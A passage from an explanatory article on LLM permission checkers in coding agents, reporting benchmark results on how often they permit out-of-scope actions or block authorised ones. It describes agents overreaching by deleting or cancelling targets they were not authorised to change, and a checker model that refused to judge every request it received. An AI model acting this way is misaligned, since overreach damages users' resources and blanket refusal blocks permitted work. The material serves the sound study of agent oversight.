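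The experiment mainly measures attention, because the commands were clearly dangerous. It does not show whether people or the classifier are better at judging what an ambiguous request allows. The testers may also have been less careful because their own code was not at risk, although Anthropic's reported 97% approval rate for ordinary users suggests that those users rarely refuse either. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this experiment.

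Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

### Requests that leave the limits open

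*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. Some name the target, as in "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while others only hint at it, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a fixed rule based on ticket, owner and environment determines which targets the agent may change. Permitted and forbidden targets are similar and often have nearly identical names.

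The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, meaning they affected a forbidden target, and auto mode permitted 115 of them (81.0%). But the classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Of the 160 actions it did check, it permitted 64 of the 91 that were out of scope (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that were authorised (31.9%).

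Auto mode was stricter with requests about production systems and other shared resources. It blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in these requests, compared with 9.2% elsewhere, but still permitted 74.7% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 88.1% elsewhere. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to how risky a command looks instead of checking whether the user authorised that particular target.

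In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer software for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the 128 requests to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code and recorded every action that reached each product's checker.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions permitted | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
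| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Comparing the two rates within each row of the table is more informative than comparing the checkers with each other, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones, and Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code did slightly better, blocking a larger share of out-of-scope actions (46%) than of authorised ones (37%). None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test gives no good evidence that any of the checkers could distinguish the two kinds of action.

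### Why the published miss rates differ so much

Anthropic's 17% and Yang and colleagues' 54% to 93% come from test sets built in very different ways. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so each overreach was noticeable enough for a reviewer to catch. In AmPermBench, the label comes from a rule about owners, tickets and environments, and an out-of-scope command can look exactly like an authorised one.

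Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's files counts as out of scope, but nothing in the checker's input forbids it.

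Codex's checker shows a similar gap between test sets. In OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. In AmPermBench, a later version blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions. The two versions used different models, but the type of action probably explains more of the gap, since a checker can identify many irreversible operations without information about who owns the target.

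The missing rules do not fully explain the errors of Claude Code's checker, because its default is meant for cases that no rule covers. Applied strictly, the default would block nearly every action on a target that the agent had inferred for itself, whether the guess was right or wrong, producing few false permits and many false blocks. The classifier blocked somewhat under half of both kinds of action, so the default evidently did not determine its decisions.

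Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with the 17%. Neither their rates nor the 17% show how often an ordinary session goes wrong, since that also depends on how often agents overreach. Agents often overreach when requests are vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of agent and model without any approval step on 2,208 requests, most of them deliberately incomplete. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted changed a wrong target or went further than the task required.

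### When the checker gives no answer

Yang and colleagues sent each product's recorded checks to a more capable model from the same company to see whether that would fix the problem.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions permitted, usual model | Out-of-scope actions permitted, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Codex | 77 of 84 | 82 of 84 |
| Qwen Code | 25 of 35 | 26 of 35 |

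Claude Code's apparent large improvement came from blocking every action its first stage flagged. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, so it judged none of the doubtful actions, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, from tasks that test resistance to planted instructions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

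The result depends entirely on what Claude Code does when the checker gives no answer. If it permitted the action, the same refusals would have let every action through, since the first stage permits whatever it does not flag. Blocking is safer, but it can make a broken checker look excellent to anyone who measures only false permits. Users may not notice the fault either because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code does not show its usual notification for these denials. Codex at least distinguishes a timeout from a denial and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, tells its agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is unsafe.

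The lack of improvement in Codex and Qwen Code contrasts with OpenAI's own evaluations, in which more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted. A better model can make better use of the available evidence, but it has no access to an ownership rule that nobody wrote down. Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the same actions using the same procedure. The model that best separated authorised from out-of-scope actions still permitted 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

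### Stating what the user allows

Yang and colleagues then supplied the missing rules by adding one sentence to each request. The sentence named the permitted environment and owner and, in most cases, the permitted software component. For the deletion task, it limited the agent to login component files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex. It did not list individual targets, so the checkers still had to work out which ones qualified. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

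| Product | False permits, original request | False permits, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

According to the paper's abstract, these false-permit rates cover the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but according to its tables, they cover all 143 out-of-scope actions. The rates for the original requests also differ from the earlier ones because the checkers do not always give the same verdict on the same action. Claude Code's checker, for example, permitted 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

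Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, unlike changing the threshold, although the drop in false blocks for Codex could be due to chance. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when checkers received examples of each rule as well as definitions. Eleven of the twelve models then detected at least 95% of violations, up from between 79% and 89%, and all twelve raised fewer false alarms.

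A rule helps only if the checker can also tell whether a target satisfies it. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of information in their common procedure and averaged the false-permit rates over all models:

| Information about the targets | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 58% | 9% |
| Commands and their results | 62% | 2% |
| Commands, results and current attributes such as owner | 59% | 1% |

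Under the original requests, extra information about the targets did not reduce false permits. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague matters only if the user has limited the task to their own files. When the request stated this limit, the same information removed most of the remaining errors. The effect was strongest for commands that cancel a job by its number, which doesn't identify the owner. With the scope stated but no command results, the models still permitted 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they could read the results. Claude Code removes those results to protect its classifier from planted instructions, which makes some ownership rules harder to enforce.

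Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, without passing on all command results. After changes of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

A checker can also identify a violation and still permit it. Codex's checker rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but permitted 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope, so the user's limit was one of several factors in the decision.

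Yang and colleagues derived the added sentences from the benchmark's answers and did not test partial or mistaken rules, so these results show what the checkers can do when the rules are complete and correct. Yang and colleagues suggest that users state the scope in their requests or in a standing policy, and that agents ask when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how often an agent would have to ask.

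Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after its checker denied attempts to write to memory files.
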